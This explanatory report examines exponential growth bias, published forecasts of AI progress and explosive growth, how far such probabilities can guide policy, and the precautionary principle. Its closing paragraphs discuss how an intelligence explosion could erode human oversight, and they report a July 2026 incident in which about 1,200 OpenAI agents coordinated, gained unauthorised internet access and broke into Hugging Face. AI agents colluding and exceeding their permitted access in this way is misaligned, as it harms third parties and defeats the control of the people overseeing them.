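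Schonger and Sele (2020) first reported their Swiss experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. To test whether people who know about the bias can avoid it, they asked students how they thought most other participants had answered. Of those who had worked with the 26% growth rate, 83% thought most others had answered too low, but 90% had answered too low themselves.

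The students were even worse at judging the benefit of slowing the disease. Measures such as hand-washing and social distancing would cut growth from 26% to 9% a day, preventing about 986,000 cases in 30 days, but the students' median estimate was 8,600. Bad forecasts explain only part of this error. Among students who saw this question first, 66% gave a figure smaller than the difference between their own forecasts with and without the measures. This error may matter more for precaution than the bad forecasts do, because precautions often slow growth without stopping it.

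In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) showed 334 people from 43 countries three real weekly case totals from Germany, the United States, France or Spain. They didn't name the country, and they asked participants to forecast the totals for the next two weeks. Participants earned extra money for forecasts within 5% of the truth. For the early phase of the outbreaks, the median forecasts for the two weeks were 521 and 1,081 cases, while the true averages were 1,540 and 9,189. On a logarithmic scale, the median participant missed 42% of the growth in the first week and 46% over the two weeks. The forecasts curved upwards, but much less than the real numbers did.

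People who made larger forecasting errors reported washing their hands and wearing masks less, and were more tolerant of others who broke the rules. But the link with people's own behaviour was weak. Compliance differed by only about a fifth of a standard deviation between someone who forecast perfectly and someone who expected no further growth, and the bias accounted for less than 1% of the variation in compliance. Banerjee and colleagues do not claim that the bias caused the difference.

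### When nobody knows the curve

Participants in the Swiss experiment were told that the disease keeps growing by 26% a day. Technologies don't come with a fixed growth rate, so a forecaster has to judge whether the growth is exponential, how fast it is and how long it will last before calculating anything. Schonger and Sele point out that people can misjudge this. Many believe that exponential growth is always fast, so they may not recognise it while the numbers are still small.

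Banerjee and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to real forecasting, but they chose four countries that the virus had already hit hard. Some outbreaks fade early, and a participant who allowed for this would do badly on these four countries but perhaps well on a random sample.

A low forecast can also come from trend damping, the expectation that a trend will weaken. In *Trend Damping* (2013), the psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers argued that people may have adapted to a world in which most trends slow down. Their participants forecast steep or accelerating series too low but shallow or slowing ones too high, as though they expected every series to become more like a typical one.

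Damping, the habit of expecting a trend to weaken, is sensible if the trend resembles the ones that formed the habit. For technology, the evidence is mixed. Damping would have improved forecasts of the airspeed record, but the solar forecasts show the errors it can cause. It would have made Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs worse for about the first decade, when those forecasts had no significant bias, and slightly better after that.

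A forecaster who damps a trend because growth might stop may give the same number as one who has exponential growth bias. Suppose you think a technology is equally likely to double every four months for two years, which is 64-fold growth, or to stall after one doubling. If you have to give a single figure, you might choose the average, 33-fold, or the geometric mean, about 11-fold. If the growth then continues, either forecast will look like exponential growth bias. To tell the difference, we would have to ask what growth rate you expected, because forecasting 11-fold growth is a mistake if you expected a doubling every four months, but not if you thought growth might stop.

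In April 2020, researchers asked experts and laypeople how many people in the United Kingdom would catch Covid-19 by the end of the year. Teichman and Zamir report a median estimate of 4 million for the experts and 250,000 for the laypeople. The outcome was about 6.4 million, so the experts' median was too low by a factor of 1.6 and the laypeople's by a factor of 26. The experts also knew more about how diseases spread, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the laypeople's error came from the arithmetic of exponential growth.

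None of these experiments asked people about AI. The bias probably affects judgements of AI too, since it appears with money, plants and diseases. But it's hard to say how large the bias is for AI, because we don't know the correct answers to compare people's judgements with.

### Expecting too much

People who think linearly can also expect too much, especially early on. Suppose an investor correctly expects a technology to become ten times better in ten years, but assumes it will improve by the same amount each year. After five years, the investor expects it to be 5.5 times better. If growth is exponential, it will be only 3.2 times better, and the investor may give up on the technology just before the larger gains begin. Lammers and colleagues found the same pattern in estimates of coronavirus cases, which were too high for the early days and too low for the later ones.

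The bias also makes limits seem further away than they are, as with the duckweed. Teichman and Zamir use it to explain why people join pyramid schemes, in which members profit only by recruiting others. If every member recruits two people a month, membership triples monthly. After 21 months, a scheme that started with one person would need more members than there are people in the world. Someone who underestimates this growth will think there is plenty of time left to profit.

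Technology has similar limits. Suppose spending on a technology starts at 0.1% of world output and this share grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for spending on AI computing. Spending would exceed world output within eight years. A linear thinker, who adds the first year's increase of 0.15 percentage points every year, would expect that to take more than 600 years. So the same person can underestimate how powerful a technology will be in three years and overestimate how long its growth can last.

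People also misjudge growth by treating a short boom as a lasting trend. A technology that normally improves by 50% a year might triple in a single year because of a one-off increase in spending. Someone who assumes it will keep tripling will forecast 243-fold growth over five years, counting the boom year. If growth returns to normal after that year, the actual figure is about 15-fold. Someone who assumes linear growth, with the boom year's gain repeated each year, will forecast 11-fold growth, which is much closer. Correcting exponential growth bias improves a forecast only if the assumed growth rate is roughly right.

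People's estimates of a growth rate can depend on what they want to be true. Teichman and Zamir say that motivated reasoning, the tendency to process information in ways that lead to a desired conclusion, is one influence on how strongly people show the bias. It could push estimates of AI progress up or down. Someone who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to believe that a boom will last, while someone who would have to pay for safety measures may prefer to think that progress is about to level off.

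People's confidence in their judgments about exponential growth is a poor guide to their accuracy. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier research in which the people who knew least about exponential growth and applied linear thinking most consistently were especially sure of their forecasts. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) compared computer science students with language students on questions about graphs of exponential growth. The computer science students were more confident and found the questions easier, but before any teaching they did no better.

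### New risks and late laws

People seem to judge exponential growth better when they have experience with it. In a study by the psychologist Gideon Keren, Israelis judged compound inflation better than Canadians did, possibly because they had lived through very high inflation and could see its results every month. Participants in another experiment made 100 forecasts of a growing series, one step at a time, and learned the correct value after each. Their forecasts were very accurate. People get no such practice with a new technology or a disaster that has never happened.

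Experience doesn't always help, though. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, people from countries with more than 999 cases underestimated growth more than people from countries with fewer than 100. For the first forecast week, the median person missed 57% of the growth in the worse-hit countries and 30% in the less affected ones. The researchers couldn't explain this, but suggested that hope or official messages that the end was near may have contributed.

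Teichman and Zamir argue that, as a result, the law tends to respond late to exponential growth, above all when a risk is new or rare. Officials may underestimate the growth themselves, or they may wait because voters underestimate it and object to measures that seem out of proportion. In March 2020, New York's mayor kept the public schools open until the city's head of disease control threatened to resign. The British government had been inclined to wait but ordered a lockdown after a report from Imperial College London projected how far the virus would spread if nothing changed.

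These cases fit the argument but can't prove it, as Teichman and Zamir accept. Governments have other reasons to delay, since the burdens of acting are immediate and visible, while the benefits are uncertain and consist of harms avoided. Also, nearly all the experiments tested individuals making quick judgements alone. Wagenaar and Sagaria did include members of a Pennsylvania state conservation committee, but those members were answering a questionnaire, whereas a legislature takes months over a bill and hears from experts.

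Teichman and Zamir mainly propose giving experts a larger role in such decisions. Their model is Britain's Climate Change Committee, an expert body set up by the Climate Change Act in 2008. It advises the government on emissions limits for each five-year period, but elected politicians still decide. They also want courts to allow for the bias when judging early measures. A judge who sees a harsh restriction imposed when there are only a few cases of a disease might strike it down as disproportionate, even though acting early may allow milder restrictions overall.

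They say it would be overly cautious for governments to treat everything that grows quickly as an emergency, and recommend close monitoring while the shape of the growth is still unclear. They also warn that small changes in assumptions can make expert models differ widely.

Their case is strongest for loans, where the contract guarantees that the debt will compound. They propose that lenders state the cost in dollars, so that borrowers don't have to work it out from an interest rate. They also suggest that lenders shouldn't charge interest on interest within a repayment period. For a new technology, a regulator who corrects for the public's bias still has to decide whether the growth will continue, and the bias gives no reason to think that it will.

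### What helps

Paying people to be accurate has not reduced the bias. Teichman and Zamir cite one experiment in which raising the top reward from $15 to $75 made no difference, and another in which prizes made people spend longer on their answers without improving them. In one comparison, people who had to use a calculator or pencil and paper did no better than people who weren't allowed to. A calculator doesn't help someone who multiplies the growth rate by the number of periods instead of compounding it. Computer programs that support the whole forecast may help somewhat.

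Explaining the bias has had mixed results. Economics and business students who had taken relevant courses were less biased than others but still biased. In a field experiment in rural China, teaching people about compound interest greatly increased their pension contributions. But an analysis that combined 201 estimates of the effects of financial education found almost no long-run effect.

Lammers and colleagues had more success with a short instruction. They told some participants that many people wrongly imagine linear growth and that American cases were doubling every three days. These participants' estimates of recent cases then curved upwards more, though still less than the real numbers. In another experiment, all participants were given the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, and were asked to forecast the number 15 days later. At that rate, cases would grow 32-fold.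 Some participants had to write down a figure for every third day in between, so that each step was one doubling. Their final forecasts were 2.7 times as high as those of participants who went straight to day 15.

Both groups that received help were also more supportive of social distancing than their comparison groups. The differences were statistically significant ($p = 0.019$ and $p = 0.024$), but the paper doesn't report how large they were. Participants answered right after the exercise, so we don't know whether the change lasted.

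A graph's scale also affects how well people read exponential growth. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal percentage changes, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether this helps. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suspected that the answer depended on the task, and they gave 95 students the same made-up case numbers on one scale or the other. With the ordinary linear scale, 86% correctly read off the number of cases on a given day, compared with 42% on the logarithmic scale. But when students were asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% were right with the logarithmic scale and 60% with the linear one.

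When the students forecast a specific number, they guessed too low on the linear scale and too high on the logarithmic one. Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic scale, so if the result carries over, their readers will recognise steady doubling more easily but may overestimate future growth.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues then showed the students two slides that explained the graph. On the linear scale, the average forecast rose from 414 to 615 among the computer scientists and from 282 to 406 among the language students. The correct answer was 640. Some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions about the same data twice, because no group repeated the test without the slides. Banerjee and colleagues found that people made better forecasts from plain numbers than from a graph, which suggests that a chart should at least include the figures.

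The largest improvements came from changing the question. Schonger and Sele divided 459 students into four groups. All groups faced the same disease, but some learned its daily growth rate and others its doubling time. Some had to estimate the number of cases after 30 days, while others had to estimate how long it would take to reach a million cases. Each group also judged the benefit of slowing the disease, either in cases avoided or in days gained:

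| Information given and answer required | Underestimated growth | Median answer (correct) | Underestimated the benefit of slowing it | Median answer (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, cases | 90% | 15,000 (999,253) | 94% | 8,600 (986,330) |
| Doubling time, cases | 67% | 256,000 (997,376) | 87% | 82,000 (984,271) |
| Growth rate, time | 42% | 30 days (30) | 44% | 60 days (50) |
| Doubling time, time | 21% | 30 days (30) | 36% | 50 days (50) |

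When people were given doubling times instead of growth rates, their median forecast of cases was 17 times as high, though still only a quarter of the correct figure. Asking them about time instead of the number of cases helped more, and with both changes the median answers were correct. Asking about time helped partly because errors in time look smaller. Someone who thinks the disease will take 36 days to reach a million cases, when it will take 30, is wrong by 20%. The same belief about its speed implies only about 314,000 cases on day 30, an error of 69%. But the share of people who underestimated growth also fell, from 90% to 42% with growth rates and from 67% to 21% with doubling times, which a change of units alone wouldn't cause.

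Forecasts of AI could use the same approach, asking when METR's time horizon would grow from 320 minutes to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, instead of how long it will be in two years. That would take about 32 months on METR's slowest trend and about 14 on its fastest. That range is still wide, but a government can compare it directly with the time it needs to pass a law.

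## What probabilities do forecasters give, and how far can they be trusted?

Most published forecasts of AI give a year for some event or the probability that it will happen by a certain year. The probabilities run from 0.4% to 80%, but they describe different events, so only part of the spread reflects disagreement among forecasters.

### The events behind the numbers

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, called it "plausible but far from certain" that world output would grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and if that continues, growth will not reach 30%. Over the past 10,000 years, though, growth has sped up. Annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. One more tenfold rise would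 bring it to 30%.

Davidson attributes the long acceleration to a loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI that can replace workers and researchers could restart the loop. Davidson also reports estimates by Cotra, then his colleague, for AI that raises world growth to 20–30% a year.

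Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI specialists, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The researchers described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days. Under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days. Participants gave each scenario a probability and forecast US economic growth, overall and under each one.

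The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a panel's forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panelists estimated how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it does.

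The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new forecasts on 10 November. One is for a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Another is for AI that can automate all white-collar work.

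At the other extreme, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in their essay contest entry *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give less than a 1% chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less.

| Source | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | World output grows by over 30% a year before 2100 | None | Plausible but far from certain |
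| Cotra, reported in 2021 | AI drives world growth to 20–30% a year | None | About 50% by 2050, 80% by 2100 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI does nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less by 2043 | None | 0.4% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024, cited by Karger and colleagues | Growth far above historical rates by 2100 | AI that can broadly replace human labour exists | About 50% |
| Karger and colleagues, survey ending February 2026 | Rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 | None | Economists 14%, superforecasters 13%, public 18% |
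| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | None | 80% before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Year in which most of the panel agrees | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027; AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely; 35–65% |

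The probabilities in the last column are for different events, so their average would not be meaningful. One person could, without contradiction, give 14% to rapid progress by 2030, 40% to AGI by 2050 and 5% to explosive growth by 2100. The 40% is roughly what the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies for 2050, because half of its 80% falls before the median year.

Converting one estimate into another takes further assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu's 50% is conditional on AI that can replace human labour arriving in time, so to remove the condition we would multiply it by the probability of that happening. The panel's 80% is for AGI that doesn't have to do physical work or be cheap. Using that figure would give 40%, but if AI that also meets those two requirements has only a 40% chance, the result falls to 20%.

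Some of the forecasts do conflict. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 0.4% probability to an event that the judges of the 2023 essay contest had put at between about 10% and 45%. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% is also hard to reconcile with the economists' 14%, although rapid progress also requires capable robots, and the economists answered before METR's November report on Anthropic.

### Capable AI and economic growth

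A forecast of rapid AI progress is not a forecast of explosive growth. These are Karger and colleagues' median forecasts for yearly growth of US output, with the range from the median 10th to the median 90th percentile where the paper gives one:

| Group | 2045–49, overall | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
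| AI specialists | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0%) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist would expect growth of only 3.5% two decades later. Economists mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure bottlenecks and the gradual effects of earlier technologies. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. The two imaginary forecasters who agreed about the time-horizon trend disagreed in the same way about explosive growth. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved.

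We can't tell from the survey how likely its participants thought 30% growth was. Some experts forecast growth well above 10%, but the researchers counted those answers as 10% when they pooled the forecasts. The scenarios also leave out stagnation, so anyone who expected AI to stall had to choose slow progress, which already includes large advances. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and region, but that can't correct for a greater interest in AI among those who took part.

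### Multiplying many steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached 0.4% by multiplying ten probabilities. They gave 60% to inventing the algorithms, 40% to AI that learns faster than people, 16% to a running cost below $25 an hour, 60% to cheap and capable robots, and 46% to enough chips and electricity. The other five are the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), by delays that AI itself causes (90%), by war (70%), by pandemics (90%) and by depressions (95%):

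$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.16 \times 0.6 \times 0.46 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.004$$

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply the probabilities of ten steps, which have a geometric mean of 58%. Someone who finds each number reasonable can still be surprised by the product, because even ten steps at 80% give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result, so they ask whether they ignored links between the steps or left out other routes to the same outcome.

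When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy, so that each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, or hard, so that each has a 20% chance. Each step considered alone then has a 57.5% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%. The correct answer is about 30%, roughly 75 times as high, because the chance that all ten steps succeed is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, if AI is easy and almost zero if it is hard. Success at the first step is evidence that AI is easy, which raises the chance for the second step to 82%, and success at both raises the chance for the third to 92%.

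Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this mistake. They assume that a world on course for such AI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. Links between steps can also lower the final probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think, for example, that success in AI would make war and regulation more likely. Whether they adjusted enough is a matter of judgement, because nobody has seen how people act once the first five steps have succeeded.

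Leaving out a route to the outcome also lowers the estimate. If a second, independent route had a 20% chance, the total would be at least 20% however many steps the first route had. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders kept their steps general to allow for this, and they argue that such AI will almost certainly run on ordinary silicon chips. Their steps fit the contest's demanding definition, but they fit explosive growth or an intelligence explosion less well, because AI that automated research without cheap robots could speed up technology enormously without meeting that definition. So their 0.4% estimate is not evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

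### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Scores on all three depend on the general progress of language models, so the three underestimates largely reflect the same mistake. They are also weak evidence about the accuracy of economic growth forecasts, because a model can do much better on exams before firms find much use for it.

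A panel's median can also hide large differences between its members. The median forecasts were low, but a quarter of the institute's superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems in a programming benchmark by 2030. As results come in, the institute hopes to find out which members were most accurate and what else those members believe.

Other forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that rate, a development the scenario placed two years away would take just over three. Part of the error was in the starting point. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that, when it wrote *AI 2027*, it overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers because METR had not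 yet published its study of the question.

How accurate the scenario has been depends on the measure. Lifland and colleagues, grading their own scenario, calculated that by November 2026 AI was speeding up AI research as much as they had predicted for five months later. Naam used the companies' figures for real research tasks and found that the scenario overstated the length of the tasks AI could complete more than a hundredfold. Policymakers have more reason to watch the speed of research if they worry about an intelligence explosion, and AI's performance on real tasks if they worry about jobs.

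In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI found that a larger group of forecasters had also predicted too much progress for 2025, but advised the group as a whole not to revise its views much. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so the actual scores provide some test of their timelines. The test is weak because people can expect the same scores and disagree about how much they matter. Epoch AI describes this disagreement as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company.

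Bold claims by individuals have often failed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, that year. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's prediction as mostly false and McLau's as false. But forecasts given a 60% chance should fail four times in ten, so one failure can't show that McLau's number was too high. He may have been wrong mainly about the timing. In November 2026, Mother Jones reported that an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, with the company's Claude model.

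Some careful forecasts made in 2026 underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. The group infers from METR's report that the speed-up did reach that level. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to TheZvi.

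Forecasters have also changed their minds repeatedly. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, the forecasters it tracks generally moved their dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project followed the same pattern. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only small changes and said the group felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

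Changing a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable. A steady drift in one direction would suggest a bias, since anyone who expects to have shorter timelines next year should shorten them now. These forecasts moved in both directions, so they show no clear bias of that kind. But a median that moves by three years in three months should make us doubt any narrow range around it.

### What two more doublings would tell us

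To see how much new evidence should change a forecast, start with even odds between continued exponential growth, $G$, and growth that will level off, $L$. Then suppose the technology grows on trend for two more doubling times. Call this evidence $D$. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(L \mid D)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(D \mid L)}$$

With even odds at the start, everything depends on how likely each hypothesis made the evidence. Continued growth multiplies the level by four over two doubling times. Count measured growth as "on trend" if it is at least threefold, and suppose the measurement is within a factor of 1.5 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. Continued growth then has a 76% chance of producing the evidence. For an S-curve, the chance depends on how close to its ceiling the technology already was:

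| Share of ceiling reached at the start | True growth over the period | Chance of measuring at least threefold growth | Probability of continued growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9-fold | 74% | 51% |
| 10% | 3.1-fold | 52% | 59% |
| 25% | 2.3-fold | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 1.6-fold | 6% | 93% |

The same two doublings raise the probability of continued growth to 93% if the sceptic expected a near ceiling, but leave it almost unchanged at 51% if the sceptic expected a distant one. Someone who considers all four ceilings equally likely ends up at 66%, and most of the remaining probability of levelling off is on the more distant ceilings. The comparison also leaves out accelerating growth, which would easily pass the threefold test, so two doublings don't favour steady growth over accelerating growth.

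The same rule applies to surprising results. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, which made the median date for a superhuman AI researcher February 2027. This assumes that the model is sound and that an unlikely result happened. Suppose you had instead given a 10% chance to another explanation, such as a measurement flaw, and that an estimate that high was 20% likely under that explanation and 4% likely under the model. The odds of the other explanation against the model are then $0.1 \times 0.2$ to $0.9 \times 0.04$, so its probability rises from 10% to 36%.

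That possibility is realistic. The 1.7 figure rests on METR's central estimate. At 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's speed-up would be only 1.24, within the range Greenblatt had expected. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Lifland and colleagues also looked for faults in their model but reached no strong conclusion.

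Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes TheZvi, agrees that timelines should get shorter but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. His caution seems justified because so much of the November change rests on one redacted report about one company.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

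The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Much of their reasoning also applies to forecasts of explosive growth.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. An AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no adequate theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. People who judge ordinary questions well may not judge unprecedented ones well, and their accuracy on rare events is very hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of a hundred unrelated disasters and another gives 0.1%. If none happens, that outcome was only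 about 2.5 times as likely under the second forecaster's estimates as under the first's, although the estimates differ tenfold. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government needs to justify burdensome restrictions to citizens who disagree, and that it can't do so by citing an expert's intuition.

The objection is weak for short forecasts of well-measured trends. Farmer and Lafond tested thousands of forecasts of technology costs, and anyone can score a benchmark forecast within a year or two. The objection is much stronger for explosive growth, because the answer depends heavily on the choice of past cases. Davidson describes a survey in which experts expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. A normal distribution with those values leaves practically no chance of explosive growth, but simple curves fitted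 to 10,000 years of world output predict it within decades. Davidson notes that nobody asked the experts directly about explosive growth or showed them the longer record, either of which might have changed their answers.

One reply is to use a range, because a single estimate of 20% seems more precise than it is, while a government can see from "between 1% and 50%" what it has to plan for. The width is a drawback, though, and a range taken from published forecasts still depends on who happened to be asked. For the event in the 2023 contest, the published figures already differ by a factor of more than 100.

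Another approach is to compare several models, as Lifland and colleagues did. They extended recent trends in research skill, in employees' reports of their own productivity, and in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles. Most of their methods put a superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. But several rely on data from the same company, so a mistake in those data could shift them all together, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. A simpler model with eight parameters, which Kwa published through METR in February 2026, predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. A critique reproduced on Longterm Wiki found that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Project's model could move its forecast for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

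It is more practical to choose policies that make sense across the whole range of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends testing a strategy against several scenarios rather than trying to pick the right one. These include the rapid automation of AI research in *AI 2027* and the view of economic sceptics, who expect AI to transform the economy in the 2040s or later. Zvi applies the same test, rejecting plans that would take until after 2027 to work as well as plans that fail if nothing decisive happens by then.

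Independent measurement of how fast AI research is progressing would probably pass this test, since it costs little and would be useful whether the chance of an intelligence explosion were 1% or 50%. The industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues want is much harder to defend at 1% than at 50%. To justify a measure that expensive, a government has to narrow the range of probabilities or adopt a rule for precaution that doesn't use them.

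## What does precaution ask for, and does it need a probability?

The precautionary principle is the best-known approach to acting against a possible harm without a reliable probability. It is a family of rules based on the idea that lack of certainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Most of these rules came from environmental policy, where regulators had often waited for proof that a substance was dangerous. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, that proof often came too late to prevent severe damage from asbestos and other hazards.

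Writers on precaution often cite three short texts. Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* starts from the Bergen Declaration of 1990, in which ministers at the UN Economic Commission for Europe agreed that scientific uncertainty should not delay measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. At Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments adopted almost the same rule but limited it to "cost-effective" measures. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference went further, calling for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

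In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that all such rules have the same three parts: how bad the harm must be, how well supported the link between activity and harm must be, and what response follows (Turner and Hartzell 2004, *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*). In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel treats the three parts as adjustable for each problem. The table includes two extreme versions that critics stated in order to attack them: Manson's "catastrophe principle" and a strong version from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

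| Version | How bad must the harm be? | How well supported must it be? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen, 1990 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures |
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
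| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects may be unproven | Take precautions; proponents bear the burden of proof |
| Manson's catastrophe principle | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Take the precaution |
| Sunstein's strong version | Any risk to health, safety or the environment | Speculative evidence is enough | Regulate, even at high cost |

Weak versions, such as Bergen and Rio, only rule out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Turner and Hartzell point out that people who take no precautions still comply with the Rio wording, as long as they don't use that excuse. A company could cite the cost instead. Strong versions require action, and they usually also cover milder harms or require less evidence. None of the five versions mentions a probability, but under Bergen, Rio and Wingspread someone still has to judge whether a threat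 exists.

### From fast growth to harm

"Technology will grow exponentially" doesn't meet the harm condition in any version of the precautionary principle, because it is a claim about speed. The number of transistors per chip kept doubling for decades without causing a catastrophe. To get from speed to harm, we need at least two more premises: that the technology will become able to do serious damage, and that this will happen before protection is ready. To justify a particular precaution, we also have to show that it would help.

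Chan and colleagues argue that the second premise is more likely to hold in some fields than in others. In computer security, AI could speed up both attacks and defences. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

Suppose that, at today's pace, a dangerous capability is six years of research away and protection against it is five years away. Three of the five years are research, which AI can speed up. The other two are for building factories and passing laws, and they take the same time however fast the research goes. At today's pace, protection arrives a year before the danger. If AI makes research four times as fast, the danger arrives after 18 months and protection after 33, which leaves 15 months without protection. The danger arrives first whenever research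 becomes more than 1.5 times as fast. If factories and laws took no time, protection would arrive first at any speed.

Chan and colleagues describe two other ways an intelligence explosion could cause harm. As AI does more of the research, people may lose the chance and the expertise to notice problems. A state might also turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Neither danger depends on the exact shape of the growth curve, and AI can cause some harm without any further growth. In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated with one another, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

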